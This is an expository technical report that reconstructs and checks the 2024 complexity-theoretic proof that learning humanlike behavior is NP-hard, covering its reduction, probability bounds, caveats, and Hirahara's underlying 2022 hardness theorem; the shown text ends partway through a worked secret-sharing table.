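# The reduction and complexity assumptions behind the 2024 proof that learning human behavior is NP-hard

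## What the theorem says and the concepts needed to check it

The Ingenia Theorem states that no efficient method can learn humanlike behavior from samples of what people do. It is a claim in computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*, presented the theorem with a short proof. The hard part of the proof comes from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022).

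The theorem is named after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer in a thought experiment who tries to build a human-level AI by machine learning under better conditions than any real engineer has. The data contain no errors, sampling is unbiased, and the engineer can freely use any learning method, present or future. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation. They describe the engineer's task as "possible in principle but provably infeasible". It is possible in principle because, if some computation generates human behavior, a program that reproduces the behavior exists. The theorem is that finding such a program takes too long. They conclude that claims that human-level AI is inevitable are false, and that any system engineers build in the next few decades can only be a "decoy" for a human mind.

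### Efficient algorithms and hard problems

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that on an input of n bits it takes at most about n^c steps for some fixed number c. At n = 100, an algorithm that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that needs 2^n takes about 10^30. The definition is crude, since it counts even an algorithm that needs n^50 steps as efficient. But it is convenient because a polynomial-time procedure can call another polynomial-time procedure polynomially many times and still run in polynomial time overall, a property the 2024 proof relies on.

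**P** is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. One example is deciding whether a set of linear equations over bits has a solution. The equations x + y = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1, with sums modulo 2, have no solution, because adding all three gives 0 = 1. The same method of eliminating variables is fast even for thousands of equations.

**NP** is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The usual example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. For (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z), setting x true, y false and z true works, and one reading of the formula confirms it. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible assignments, and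 nobody knows an algorithm that finds a satisfying one in polynomial time for every satisfiable formula.

A problem is **NP-hard** if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. SAT is one example. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved, and the word "provably" above should be read with that in mind. Van Rooij and colleagues use "intractable" to mean NP-hard, so showing that a problem is infeasible takes a further assumption, of the kind that Guerzhoy (2026) calls "widely believed but unproven" in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*.

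Proofs transfer hardness from one problem to another with a **reduction**, a procedure that solves the first problem by using a solver for the second. Suppose a machine can add, subtract, square, and divide by four, but has no multiplication key. It can still multiply, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. For 7 and 5, that gives (144 − 4)/4 = 35. Multiplication therefore reduces to squaring. A fast way to square would give a fast way to multiply, so if multiplication were slow on every possible machine, squaring would be slow too.

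To show that a new problem is hard, one has to show that a solver for it could be used to solve an old hard problem. Using a solver for the old problem to solve the new one shows only that the new problem is no harder than the old. In the 2024 proof, the old problem is Perfect-vs-Chance and the new one is AI-by-Learning, both defined below. The proof assumes that a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning exists, called the learner here, and uses it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

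A learner works from random samples, and any run can fail on an unlucky draw, so the proof needs a notion of efficiency that allows some error. **BPP** is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to coin flips answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. For example, an algorithm can test whether two expressions, such as (a + b)(a − b) and a² − b², are the same polynomial by plugging in random whole numbers and comparing the results. Equal polynomials always agree, so the algorithm errs only when two different polynomials agree at the chosen point. If each number comes from a range of N values, this happens with probability at most d/N for polynomials of degree at most d, so a range of 3d values keeps the chance of error to at most 1/3.

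The figure of 2/3 is a convention, because repeating the algorithm reduces the error. The University at Buffalo lecture notes *CSE696 Week 6* prove this by running the algorithm many times and taking the majority answer, which makes the chance of error fall exponentially with the number of runs. By their formula, 1,440 runs are enough to bring the error of an algorithm that is right 60 percent of the time below one in a million. The method also works for an algorithm that beats a coin flip by at least 1/n^d for some fixed d, because the number of runs needed grows roughly with the square of n^d, which is polynomial. If the advantage were only 1/2^n, the method would need exponentially many runs.

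The last concept is the **promise problem**. The input is guaranteed to be one of two kinds, and the task is to tell which. Any answer is acceptable on an input that breaks this guarantee. For example, suppose a string of a million bits is promised to be either all ones or half ones and half zeros. Checking twenty random positions is almost always enough to tell which. A single zero proves that the string is mixed, and twenty checks of a mixed string would miss every zero only about once in a million times. A string with three-quarters ones breaks the promise, so either answer is acceptable.

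### AI-by-Learning

Van Rooij and colleagues state Dr. Ingenia's task as a search problem, one whose answer is an object rather than a yes or a no. In slightly rearranged form it reads:

- Input: an integer K and the ability to draw samples from a distribution D.
- Output: a program of length at most K that describes an algorithm A.
- Requirement: with probability at least δ(n) over the randomness of the sampling, A satisfies Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), where the situation s comes from D_n, the distribution for situations of length n.

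Each sample is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is a behavior that a person might show in it. A situation is a string of n bits, so n measures how detailed a situation can be. A behavior is a string of m bits for some fixed m, and B is the set of all 2^m such strings. For each situation s, B_s is the set of behaviors that count as humanlike in s. B_s is always a proper subset of B, so every situation has at least one behavior that is not humanlike.

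The bound K represents the memory the engineer has for storing the finished program. An engineer who buys more memory faces a new instance with a larger K. The programming language must be able to express at least feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines. The authors also allow, but do not require, every program in the language to run in polynomial time. They do this to ensure that any hardness they find lies in the search for the program, since slow programs would make the task slow for an uninteresting reason.

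The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance level, the success rate of a program that picks a behavior blindly. With m = 3 there are eight behaviors, so if two of them are acceptable in each situation, the chance level is 0.25. If situations have n = 100 bits and ε(n) is 1/n², a good program has to choose an acceptable behavior in at least 25.01 percent of situations. If δ(n) is also 1/n², the learner may fail to produce such a program in 9,999 runs out of 10,000. These requirements are deliberately weak, because if no efficient method can meet them, none can meet stricter ones. The paper therefore presents the result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the engineer's real task.

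Both δ(n) and ε(n) must be **non-negligible**. A function f is non-negligible if there is some fixed d such that f(n) ≥ 1/n^d for all sufficiently large n. For example, 1/n³ is non-negligible, but 1/2^n is not, because it eventually drops below every 1/n^d. An efficient procedure can turn a non-negligible advantage into near certainty by repetition, whereas a negligible advantage would require too many repetitions. The definition of AI-by-Learning places no other restriction on the two functions, so a proof of hardness has to rule out even learners with success probability 1/n^10.

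The definition compares a probability over all situations with a fraction defined for a single situation s. This comparison makes sense only if B_s has the same size in every situation, which is the natural reading of the paper's simplifying assumption of a "fixed number" of behaviors.

The formal statement does not guarantee that a good program of length K exists. If none does, no learner can succeed, however much time it has. The authors add this guarantee later, in their list of Dr. Ingenia's idealized conditions, but the definition must include it for the problem to be fair.

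In the informal account, D is the distribution of human behavior, but the formal statement assumes only that D can be sampled. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) quotes the appendix to the 2024 proof as requiring the learner to work "regardless of the distribution D". A method that did well on human data but failed on some artificial distribution would therefore not solve AI-by-Learning.

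With these definitions in place the theorem is one line long: AI-by-Learning is intractable.

### Perfect-vs-Chance

The problem that carries the hardness into the proof has nothing to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves call it "somewhat unnatural" and say that it has no special connection to human cognition. Its input is a way to sample from a distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and the label y is a single bit, together with an integer k. The promise is that one of two cases holds:

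1. Some efficient program M of size at most k predicts the label perfectly: Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
2. Every program M of size at most k does no better than Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)).

Here γ is an arbitrary constant strictly between 0 and 1, and the task is to decide which case holds. The 2024 paper uses δ for both this constant and the learner's success probability, δ(n). The two are unrelated, so this report uses γ for the constant.

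The term 1/2^(n^(1−γ)) is negligible in the sense defined above, but it is small only for large n. If γ = 1/2, the term is 1/2^√n, which can be compared with the non-negligible 1/n². At n = 100, the negligible term is about 1/1,000, which is larger than the other term, 1/10,000. The two are equal at n = 256. At n = 10,000, the first has fallen to about 10^−30 and the second only to 10^−8. The whole theorem is asymptotic in this way. It describes what happens as situations grow without limit and doesn't give a size at which the difficulty begins.

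Guerzhoy's restatement of the problem gives a different bound for the chance case, 1/2 + 1/2^n, followed by a constant between 0 and 1 that the formula doesn't contain. This looks like a lost exponent rather than a deliberate change. The bound in the 2024 paper is the one to check against, because it has the same form as the one in Hirahara's theorem. The difference doesn't affect the later step from Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning, since the amount added to 1/2 is negligible in both versions. It would matter for the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance itself, because adding only 1/2^n admits fewer distributions to the chance case, and proving that narrower problem hard would take a stronger theorem than Hirahara's.

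Twenty samples are almost always enough to tell a program that predicts perfectly from one that is only guessing. But the question is about all programs up to size k, and there are about 2^k of them, so testing each one takes time exponential in k. A faster algorithm would need some way to find the right program, if there is one, without testing them all.

The program M in the perfect case must be efficient, but the chance case requires that no program of size at most k beats chance, "even inefficiently", as van Rooij and colleagues put it. A longer program might still predict well. The promise therefore excludes many distributions that fit neither case. One example is a distribution whose labels some small program predicts perfectly but slowly, if no small fast program matches it. Another is a distribution on which the best small program is right three times out of four.

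The asymmetry helps the proof. A learner for AI-by-Learning returns a program of bounded size, which need not be fast under the definition. Because the chance case also covers slow programs, no program the learner could return on such a distribution would do meaningfully better than guessing.

### From an NP problem to human behavior

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an efficient learner for AI-by-Learning exists. It would give an efficient randomized algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance, which would give one for every problem in NP. If some problem in NP has no such algorithm, then no efficient learner exists. The argument has four steps, starting from the hardness of NP problems and ending with the hardness of AI-by-Learning, and each step needs a different check.

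1. **An NP problem, such as SAT.** Is it really out of reach of efficient algorithms that flip coins? The proof needs this to be so, which amounts to assuming that NP is not contained in BPP.
2. **Perfect-vs-Chance.** Would an efficient algorithm for this problem also solve SAT? Hirahara's theorem is the authority for that. The check is whether the theorem covers the problem as the 2024 paper states it, size bound included, and how much a reduction that itself uses randomness can establish.
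3. **AI-by-Learning.** Does the learner, used as a subroutine, give the right answer to Perfect-vs-Chance in both cases, in polynomial time and with a small chance of error? This is the only step that van Rooij and colleagues had to prove for themselves.
4. **The claim about human behavior.** The mathematics concerns a learner that must cope with every distribution one can sample from, and the conclusion concerns the one distribution that people generate. Are any of the hard distributions like that one? Guerzhoy argues that the 2024 paper gives no proof that they are.

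## Running the reduction step by step

Van Rooij and colleagues reduce Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning with an algorithm that uses the learner as a subroutine. Their article sketches the algorithm and leaves the probability calculation to an appendix. The algorithm runs the learner "a large enough (yet polynomial) number of times", tests each resulting program on new samples, and answers according to how well the best one does. Two standard inequalities are enough to reconstruct the calculation from this sketch and to work out how many runs and tests the algorithm needs.

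In the sketch, the algorithm answers yes if the best program performs "non-negligibly better than chance". No algorithm can check that directly, because being non-negligible is a property of a function as n grows, and a measured accuracy, such as 0.507 at n = 100, is a single number. The test therefore has to be replaced with a cut-off. A natural choice is 1/2 + ε(n)/2, halfway between the accuracy of a coin flip and that of a good program.

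### The algorithm

The input is an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, which consists of the length n, the size bound k, and a way to draw pairs (x, y) from D. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Set K = k, and take {0,1}^n as the set of situations and {0,1} as the set of behaviors.
2. Run the learner t times, with new samples from D and new coin flips each time. This produces t programs.
3. Draw m more samples from D and run every program on all of them. A program's score is the fraction of these samples on which its output equals the label y.
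4. Keep the program with the highest score.
5. Answer "perfect" if that score is at least 1/2 + ε(n)/2, and "chance" otherwise.

In the perfect case, each situation x has exactly one acceptable behavior, the label that the perfect program predicts. There are two possible behaviors, so the chance level is 1/2.

The choice of two behaviors also makes the test in step 3 possible. In a general instance of AI-by-Learning, a sample shows one thing a person did, but other behaviors may have been just as acceptable, so a test that compared a program's output with the sample could mark acceptable outputs wrong. When only one behavior is acceptable, an output is acceptable exactly when it matches the sample.

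A one-bit behavior is very short, but the definition allows it because the length m of a behavior can be any fixed number. (From here on, m stands for the number of test samples.) With nine-bit behaviors, the algorithm could treat all 256 strings that begin with the label y as acceptable and fill in the other eight bits of each sample at random. Half of the 512 strings would then be acceptable, so the chance level would still be 1/2, and the test would depend only on the first bit.

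Step 2 has to work even though the learner nearly always fails. If δ(n) is 0.01, up to 99 runs in 100 may return a useless program, so a majority vote among the programs would not help. The algorithm can still succeed when only a few of the programs are good, because it can test each one.

The samples in step 3 must be new, because a program can contain the answers to some of the learner's samples, and a high score on those would prove little. But the algorithm can test all t programs on the same batch of m new samples, since it draws them after the learner has finished.

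### Why both answers are reliable

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a program's score strays far from its true accuracy. If a program is right with probability p on each of m independent samples, the chance that its score is p + a or higher is at most e^(−2ma²). The same limit applies to a score of p − a or lower. The union bound limits the chance that at least one of several events happens to the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent.

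In the perfect case, some program of size at most k is always right, so the learner has to find a good one with probability at least δ. This assumes that the learner works for every distribution, including D and other artificial ones. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, rejects the paper's conclusion about human behavior but accepts that, on this assumption, "the proof can go through".

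The runs are independent, so the chance that all t of them fail is at most (1 − δ)^t, which is at most e^(−δt). Suppose at least one run returns a good program, with accuracy 1/2 + ε or more. The algorithm can then give the wrong answer only if this program scores below the cut-off, at least ε/2 under its true accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is at most e^(−mε²/2). Altogether:

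Pr[wrong answer in the perfect case] ≤ e^(−δt) + e^(−mε²/2)

A bad program may beat the good one by chance in step 4, but the algorithm then answers "perfect", which is correct.

**The chance case.** Write ν for the negligible term 1/2^(n^(1−γ)). Every program of size at most k is right with probability at most 1/2 + ν. To reach the cut-off, it would have to score at least ε/2 − ν above its true accuracy, and the chance of that is at most e^(−2m(ε/2 − ν)²). Any one of the t programs could cause a false alarm, so the union bound gives:

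Pr[wrong answer in the chance case] ≤ t · e^(−2m(ε/2 − ν)²)

This holds however the learner picks its programs, even if it picks them to cause trouble.

Now let α be the error that one is willing to accept. Setting the first term of the perfect case and the whole bound of the chance case to α gives the two numbers, each rounded up:

- t = ln(1/α) / δ
- m = ln(t/α) / (2(ε/2 − ν)²)

With this m, the second term of the perfect case is at most α/t, so it hardly matters.

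The number of runs and the number of tests are both polynomial in n. Because δ and ε are non-negligible, δ(n) ≥ 1/n^a and ε(n) ≥ 1/n^b for some fixed exponents a and b and all large n. It is enough to run 8·ln(t/α)/ε² tests once n is also large enough that ν is below ε/4. The number of runs then grows no faster than n^a, and the number of tests no faster than n^(2b) times log n. A small advantage ε adds more work than a small success probability δ, since halving ε roughly quadruples the tests while halving δ only doubles the runs.

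The algorithm needs the values of t and m before it starts, but the definition doesn't ensure that δ(n) and ε(n) are easy to compute. The algorithm can use 1/n^a and 1/n^b in their place, with a and b written into it as constants. This works only if the same a and b hold for every distribution. If each distribution had its own exponents, no single polynomial number of runs would be enough for all of them. The definition makes δ and ε functions of n alone, so on the natural reading the same exponents do hold for every distribution.

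### A worked example

If n = 100, δ(n) = ε(n) = 0.01, γ = 1/2 and α = 0.01, the learner succeeds in one run out of a hundred, and a good program is right 51 percent of the time.

The number of runs is ln(100)/0.01, or 4.605/0.01, which rounds up to 461. The exact chance that 461 runs all fail is 0.99^461, about 0.97 percent. (Without the approximation by e^(−δt), 459 runs would do.)

The cut-off is a score of 0.505. The negligible term is 1/2^10, about 0.00098, so in the chance case a program's true accuracy can be as high as 0.50098. That leaves a gap of 0.005 − 0.00098 = 0.00402 below the cut-off. The number of tests is therefore ln(46,100) / (2 × 0.00402²) ≈ 10.74/0.0000324, or roughly 332,000.

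With 332,000 tests, a program passes if it gets at least 167,660 right. The best possible program in the chance case averages about 166,324 correct answers, and a good program in the perfect case averages about 169,320. The standard deviation is about 288 correct answers, so both averages are more than four standard deviations from the cut-off. The probability that any of the 461 programs passes in the chance case is at most 0.99 percent by Hoeffding's inequality, and below 0.1 percent by the usual normal approximation. The probability that a good program misses the cut-off in the perfect case is less than one in ten million.

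The algorithm therefore errs less than 1 percent of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. The definition of BPP permits an error rate of up to one-third, and meeting that limit would take only 110 runs and about 179,000 tests.

The example needs about 153 million program runs but only 332,000 samples for testing, because all the programs are tested on the same batch. The next figures still use α = 0.01 and γ = 1/2, with δ(n) = ε(n) = 1/n.

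| n | Runs of the learner | Tests per program | Program runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 461 | 332,000 | 1.5 × 10^8 |
| 1,000 | 4,606 | 26 million | 1.2 × 10^11 |
| 10,000 | 46,052 | 3.1 billion | 1.4 × 10^14 |

The total grows roughly with the cube of n. That is expensive, but it is polynomial, and the proof asks for nothing more.

At n = 100, the negligible term raises the number of tests that suffices from about 215,000 to 332,000. For a weaker learner, with ε(n) = 1/n², the test would fail at this n, because a program in the chance case could reach the cut-off without any luck. With γ = 1/2, the cut-off for this learner exceeds the chance bound only from n = 308 on.

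The cases where n is below 308 don't invalidate the proof. Hirahara turns a logical formula into an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance in which n is greater than the square of the formula's length. Only finitely many formulas therefore lead to an n below 308, and an algorithm can store their answers in a fixed table.

### Stopping the learner and measuring its output

In the chance case, no program of length K does well enough, so no output could meet the requirement of AI-by-Learning. The learner's guarantee no longer applies, and the learner may do anything, such as run forever or return a program that is too long. The printed sketch omits both possibilities, but two simple checks deal with them.

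Suppose the learner needs at most q(n, K) steps whenever a good program exists, where q is a fixed polynomial. To limit the running time, the algorithm stops every run of the learner after q(n, K) steps and counts an unfinished run as a failure. In the perfect case, every run finishes within this limit, so the success probability remains at least δ.

If the learner's running time is polynomial only on average, the algorithm can stop each run after 2/δ times the average. By Markov's inequality, a run exceeds this limit with probability at most δ/2. Each run therefore still succeeds with probability at least δ/2, and doubling t compensates for the lower probability.

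The time limit depends on K, which can be far larger than the number of digits needed to write it. If the input contained K = 10^50 as a 51-digit number, an algorithm that took K steps would not run in time polynomial in the length of its input. Hirahara avoids this problem by writing the size bound in unary, as a string of k ones, so a number of steps polynomial in k is also polynomial in the length of the input.

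The second check discards every program longer than K bits, which only requires counting bits. Hirahara points out that some program always fits the data in these instances, and that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds one easily. The hard part is determining whether a short program fits. Without the length check, a learner could return a long program that predicts every label on a chance instance. The algorithm would then wrongly answer "perfect", and the proof would fail.

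### Running the programs it returns

Step 3 runs every program on every test sample. Van Rooij and colleagues write that this takes polynomial time because it "only involves executing *A* and counting". That is true only if A runs in polynomial time, which the definition of AI-by-Learning allows but doesn't require. Hirahara explicitly states that a learner can be used to tell the two cases apart "as long as H can be evaluated in polynomial time", where H is the set of programs the learner may return.

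A time limit solves this problem only in the chance case. Suppose the algorithm stops each test after a fixed polynomial number of steps and counts an unfinished test as a wrong answer. This is safe in the chance case because it can only lower a program's score. In the perfect case, though, the learner might return a program that is accurate but slow. Every test would then run out of time, so the program would score zero and the algorithm would wrongly answer "chance".

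A language with slow programs can even make learning trivial if the size limit is loose. The learner could output a program that contains a batch of samples and searches all programs of up to k bits, with a time limit on each, for one that fits the batch. The learner can write this program quickly because the slow search happens only when the program is run. In the perfect case, about 7k samples are enough to make the program found by the search at least 90 percent accurate. This method fails when K = k, because 7k samples of n + 1 bits each don't fit into k bits.

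The proof therefore has to require a limit on programs' running time, which the paper only allows. The simplest languages that the paper mentions already meet this requirement. Running a logical circuit or a feedforward neural network takes one pass through its parts, and a finite-state machine takes one step for each input symbol. For a general-purpose language, the definition needs a single time limit p(n) that applies to all programs. If each program had its own polynomial limit, the algorithm would have no set time at which to stop waiting for a program to finish.

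This condition narrows the theorem somewhat. Van Rooij and colleagues think it would be scientifically justified to make the stronger assumption that the language is Turing complete, meaning it can express every possible computation. Such a language includes arbitrarily slow programs, and the reduction doesn't cover a learner that may return them. This matters little in practice, because an artificial mind that needed 2^n steps to respond to a situation would be of no use to Dr. Ingenia.

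### Drawing the samples

The algorithm has to draw samples for the learner, so its running time includes the time spent drawing them. The definition of Perfect-vs-Chance specifies only "a way to sample" the distribution, not how long sampling may take. For some distributions, even a single draw takes more than polynomial time, which would make the algorithm slow however fast the learner was.

In Hirahara's version of the problem, the algorithm can draw a sample in time polynomial in the length of its input. That input includes a logical circuit that turns random bits into a pair (x, y). To draw a sample, the algorithm flips a coin for each of the circuit's input bits and computes the output. This takes time roughly proportional to the size of the circuit, which is itself part of the algorithm's input.

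The algorithm is given the circuit, while the learner may be given only the samples. This difference doesn't affect the proof, because the algorithm can use the circuit to produce the samples. If a learner also needed the circuit, the algorithm could pass it on.

### Fitting the perfect program into K bits

The last condition, which again concerns the perfect case, is that the learner's own language contains a good program of at most K bits. Otherwise the learner doesn't have to succeed. Perfect-vs-Chance provides an efficient program of at most k bits, but in a general-purpose programming language. The learner's language may be limited to neural networks, circuits or finite-state machines. For inputs of a fixed length, each of these can reproduce what an efficient program does, and the condition is met if the version in the learner's language takes at most K bits.

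If the learner's language is also general-purpose, the difference is small. Adding an interpreter of some constant length c turns a program in one such language into a program in another, so the algorithm can set K = k + c. In the chance case, it translates the learner's output back, which adds another constant. The 2024 paper's promise doesn't quite allow for these constants, since it rules out good programs only up to size k. Stating the promise with the full margin of Hirahara's theorem fixes this. In his chance case, no program does well even if it is longer than k by a factor that grows without limit as n increases, and for large n this factor covers the added constants.

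Logical circuits are harder to accommodate because a program can describe the same function in far fewer bits. Hirahara's perfect program consists mainly of θ random strings of λ bits each. To predict a label, it uses each string to select bits from a block of the input and adds the selected bits modulo 2. It may do this for up to ℓ blocks. A program stores each string once and reuses it for every block. A circuit has no loops, so it needs separate gates for each block.

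With ten strings of 1,000 bits and 50 blocks per string, the program takes up about 10,000 bits plus some fixed code. The obvious circuit has to add up about 500 selected bits in each of 500 blocks, which takes some 250,000 gates. Each gate's description has to name the two wires that feed it. If the input has two million bits, naming a wire takes about 21 bits, so the whole circuit takes up about ten million bits, a thousand times as many as the program. (In the actual construction λ is far larger compared with ℓ, but the extra factor of ℓ remains.)

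A finite-state machine does no better in this example. The obvious one reads the input from left to right and must track its position and whether the sum so far is odd or even. This takes about two states per input bit, or four million states. A neural network with a fully connected first layer needs at least one weight per input bit, which is also millions of numbers.

Hirahara's margin is too small to cover such differences in general. It grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, while the number of blocks ℓ can be a fixed power of n. If the learner's language consists of circuits, a perfect instance may therefore have no good circuit of K bits. The learner is then not required to find anything, so the algorithm may output "chance" when the correct answer is "perfect".

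A second theorem in Hirahara's paper concerns partial MCSP, the problem of finding the smallest circuit that matches an incomplete table of inputs and outputs. It cannot simply replace the first theorem, because in its chance case small circuits may be right with probability up to 1/2 + 1/n^c for some fixed c, and that advantage is not negligible. AI-by-Learning also has to be hard for learners whose advantage is only 1/n^(c+1). For such a learner, the cut-off would be below what circuits can achieve in the chance case, so the test could not distinguish the two cases. The full version of the paper also has an appendix on the hardness of learning small circuits, and a proof for circuits would have to start from a result of that kind, with a negligible advantage in the chance case.

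The reduction therefore works unchanged for a general-purpose language in which every program stops within a fixed polynomial time. For neural networks, the language in which engineers now build AI systems, the argument needs either a short network that does what Hirahara's perfect program does or a different hard problem to reduce from.

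## The 2022 theorem that supplies the hardness

Van Rooij and colleagues rely on Hirahara's 2022 theorem for the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance, and they restate it in one line as saying that the problem is intractable. The original theorem is more specific, and its proof shows what the hard instances look like. Each instance consists of samples that hide a bit behind several long random keys. Telling the perfect case from the chance case means finding out how few of the keys are enough to recover the bit.

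### The theorem and its paraphrase

The theorem in Hirahara's paper begins: "Under randomized polynomial-time one-query reductions, it is NP-hard to distinguish" two cases. With k for the size bound and D for the distribution, it reads:

- Input: a number k and a distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. A logical circuit that turns random bits into pairs represents D.
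- Perfect case: some polynomial-time program M of size k satisfies Pr[M(x) = y] = 1. Moreover, M computes a linear function, meaning that its output is the sum modulo 2 of a fixed selection of the bits of x.
- Chance case: every program M of size k · n^η satisfies Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)).

Here γ is any positive constant, and η = 1/(log log n)^O(1), where O(1) is some fixed power that the theorem doesn't specify. (Hirahara writes δ for γ and ε for η.) A one-query reduction calls the solver only once. The detailed proof gives a many-one reduction, an even simpler kind that turns a formula into one instance of the learning problem and returns the solver's answer unchanged.

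The factor n^η separates the program sizes in the two cases. It eventually outgrows every fixed power of log n, but it may be small at realistic sizes. With logarithms to base 2, if the unspecified power in η were 1, the factor would be 16 at n = 2^16 and about 1,600 at n = 2^64. If the power were 2, the factor would be 2 at n = 2^16 and about 3.4 at n = 2^64.

The 2024 version of the problem differs in several places:

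| | Hirahara | Van Rooij and colleagues | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that fail in the chance case | Up to size k · n^η | Up to size k | More distributions count as chance |
| Access to D | A circuit | "A way to sample" | The solver may have less to go on |
| Speed of the perfect program | One polynomial limit for all instances | "Efficient" | None, if one limit applies to all |
| Form of the perfect program | Linear | Any | More distributions count as perfect |
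| Conclusion | NP-hard under randomized reductions | Intractable | A stronger claim |

The first four differences preserve the hardness because they either leave the problem unchanged or make it broader, and a method that solves the broader problem also solves Hirahara's. The time limit in the third row is a polynomial t that Hirahara fixes in advance, and every perfect program must finish within t(n) steps.

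Hirahara's reduction is randomized, so a fast solver for Perfect-vs-Chance would give only fast randomized algorithms for the problems in NP, whereas NP-hardness in the usual sense would give deterministic ones.

### Satisfying a formula as cheaply as possible

Hirahara's proof starts from a problem about monotone formulas, which combine variables with "and" and "or" but never use "not". Setting every variable to true always satisfies such a formula, so the problem is to satisfy it with as few true variables as possible. An assignment's weight is the number of variables it sets to true. In a talk on the result, Hirahara used the example (x1 or x2) and (x1 or x3). Setting only x1 to true satisfies this formula with weight 1, while setting only x2 and x3 to true satisfies it with weight 2.

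The minimum monotone satisfying assignment problem is to decide whether a given formula has a satisfying assignment of weight at most a given threshold θ. The proof needs this problem to be hard even to approximate, meaning that for a large factor g, it must be NP-hard to distinguish formulas with a satisfying assignment of weight θ from formulas with none of weight up to gθ.

This hardness comes from the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem. In one form, it gives an efficient way to translate any NP problem into a list of constraints, each on a small number D of variables. If the answer to the original problem is yes, some choice of values satisfies every constraint, and if it is no, no choice satisfies more than a small fraction of them.

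A method by Dinur and Safra turns the list into a monotone formula. It introduces a true-or-false variable for each pair of an old variable and a value. The new variable is true if the old one may take that value. Each constraint becomes an "or" over the combinations of values that meet it, and the formula joins these with "and".

Suppose, for example, that three countries A, B and C all border one another, and neighbors must differ in color. With only red and blue, no coloring works. The formula has six variables, such as "A may be red". If a coloring existed, allowing one color per country would satisfy the formula with weight 3. Here the minimum weight is 4, reached by allowing red for A, blue for B and both colors for C.

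That is a gap of only 4 to 3, but stronger versions of the PCP theorem widen it. Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula by allowing g values for each old variable. If we pick one allowed value at random for each variable, we meet any given constraint with probability at least 1/g^D, so some choice of values meets at least a fraction 1/g^D of the constraints. If D = 3 and no choice meets more than one constraint in a thousand, g must be at least 10. An averaging argument extends this to assignments that allow more values for some variables than for others, with a slightly weaker bound on g.

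For the theorem on learning programs, Hirahara uses Dinur, Harsha and Kindler's version of the PCP theorem, in which D is a fixed power of log log n and the fraction is one over a polynomial in n. The learning theorem's unusual gap factor, n^(1/(log log n)^O(1)), comes from taking the D-th root of that polynomial.

Hirahara also introduced the collective minimum monotone satisfying assignment problem, which replaces the single formula with a list of short formulas. The task is to distinguish lists in which some low-weight assignment satisfies every formula from lists in which even a much heavier assignment satisfies only a few. If each formula contains at most Δ occurrences of variables, this is NP-hard for a weight factor of Δ^α, where α is some positive constant. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) raised the factor to nearly Δ. The theorem behind Perfect-vs-Chance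 needs only a list with one formula, while Hirahara's companion theorem on truth tables needs the collective version.

A relativizing proof remains valid when every algorithm in it is given the same oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers some fixed kind of question in one step. Ker-I Ko showed in 1991 that no relativizing proof could establish this hardness. Hirahara's proof is non-relativizing because it translates NP problems into ordinary formulas, and that translation fails for problems whose solutions take an oracle to check.

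### Splitting a bit into shares

Hirahara's construction also uses secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a secret bit b into shares, one for each party, so that certain sets of parties, called authorized sets, can reconstruct b and all other sets learn nothing about it. The construction has one party for each variable of the formula. A set of parties is authorized exactly when setting its variables to true and all others to false satisfies the formula.

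The scheme works from the top of the formula down. When a bit b reaches an "and" with two branches, the scheme draws a random bit r and sends r down one branch and b + r (mod 2) down the other. When b reaches an "or", the scheme sends b down both branches. A bit that reaches a variable becomes part of the corresponding party's share.

In the example (x1 or x2) and (x1 or x3), the bit r goes to the first bracket and b + r to the second. Party 1 appears in both brackets and gets both bits. Party 2 gets r, and party 3 gets b + r. Party 1 can recover b on its own by adding its two bits, since r + (b + r) = b. Parties 2 and 3 can recover b together by adding theirs.

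Party 2 has only r, a coin flip independent of b. Party 3 has only b + r, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever b is. On its own, neither party can learn anything about b, even with unlimited computing time. This matters later because the chance case must also cover slow programs.

### Hiding the shares behind keys

If the samples showed the shares openly, a short program could add them up. The reduction therefore draws a key for each party, a string of λ random bits, and uses the same keys for every sample. To hide one bit of a share, it draws a new random string z of λ bits and counts the positions where the key and z both have a 1. The mask is 0 if this count is even and 1 if it is odd. The sample contains z and the masked bit, which is the share bit plus the mask, modulo 2. A program that contains the key can recompute the mask from z and remove it.

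The table below shows one worked sample for the example formula, with keys of only four bits. The secret bit is b = 1 and the random bit is r = 0, so b + r = 1.

| Party | Key | Share bit | z | Mask | Masked bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1011 | r = 0 | 1100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1011 | b + r = 1 | 0111 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0110 | r = 0 | 1010 | 1 | 1 |
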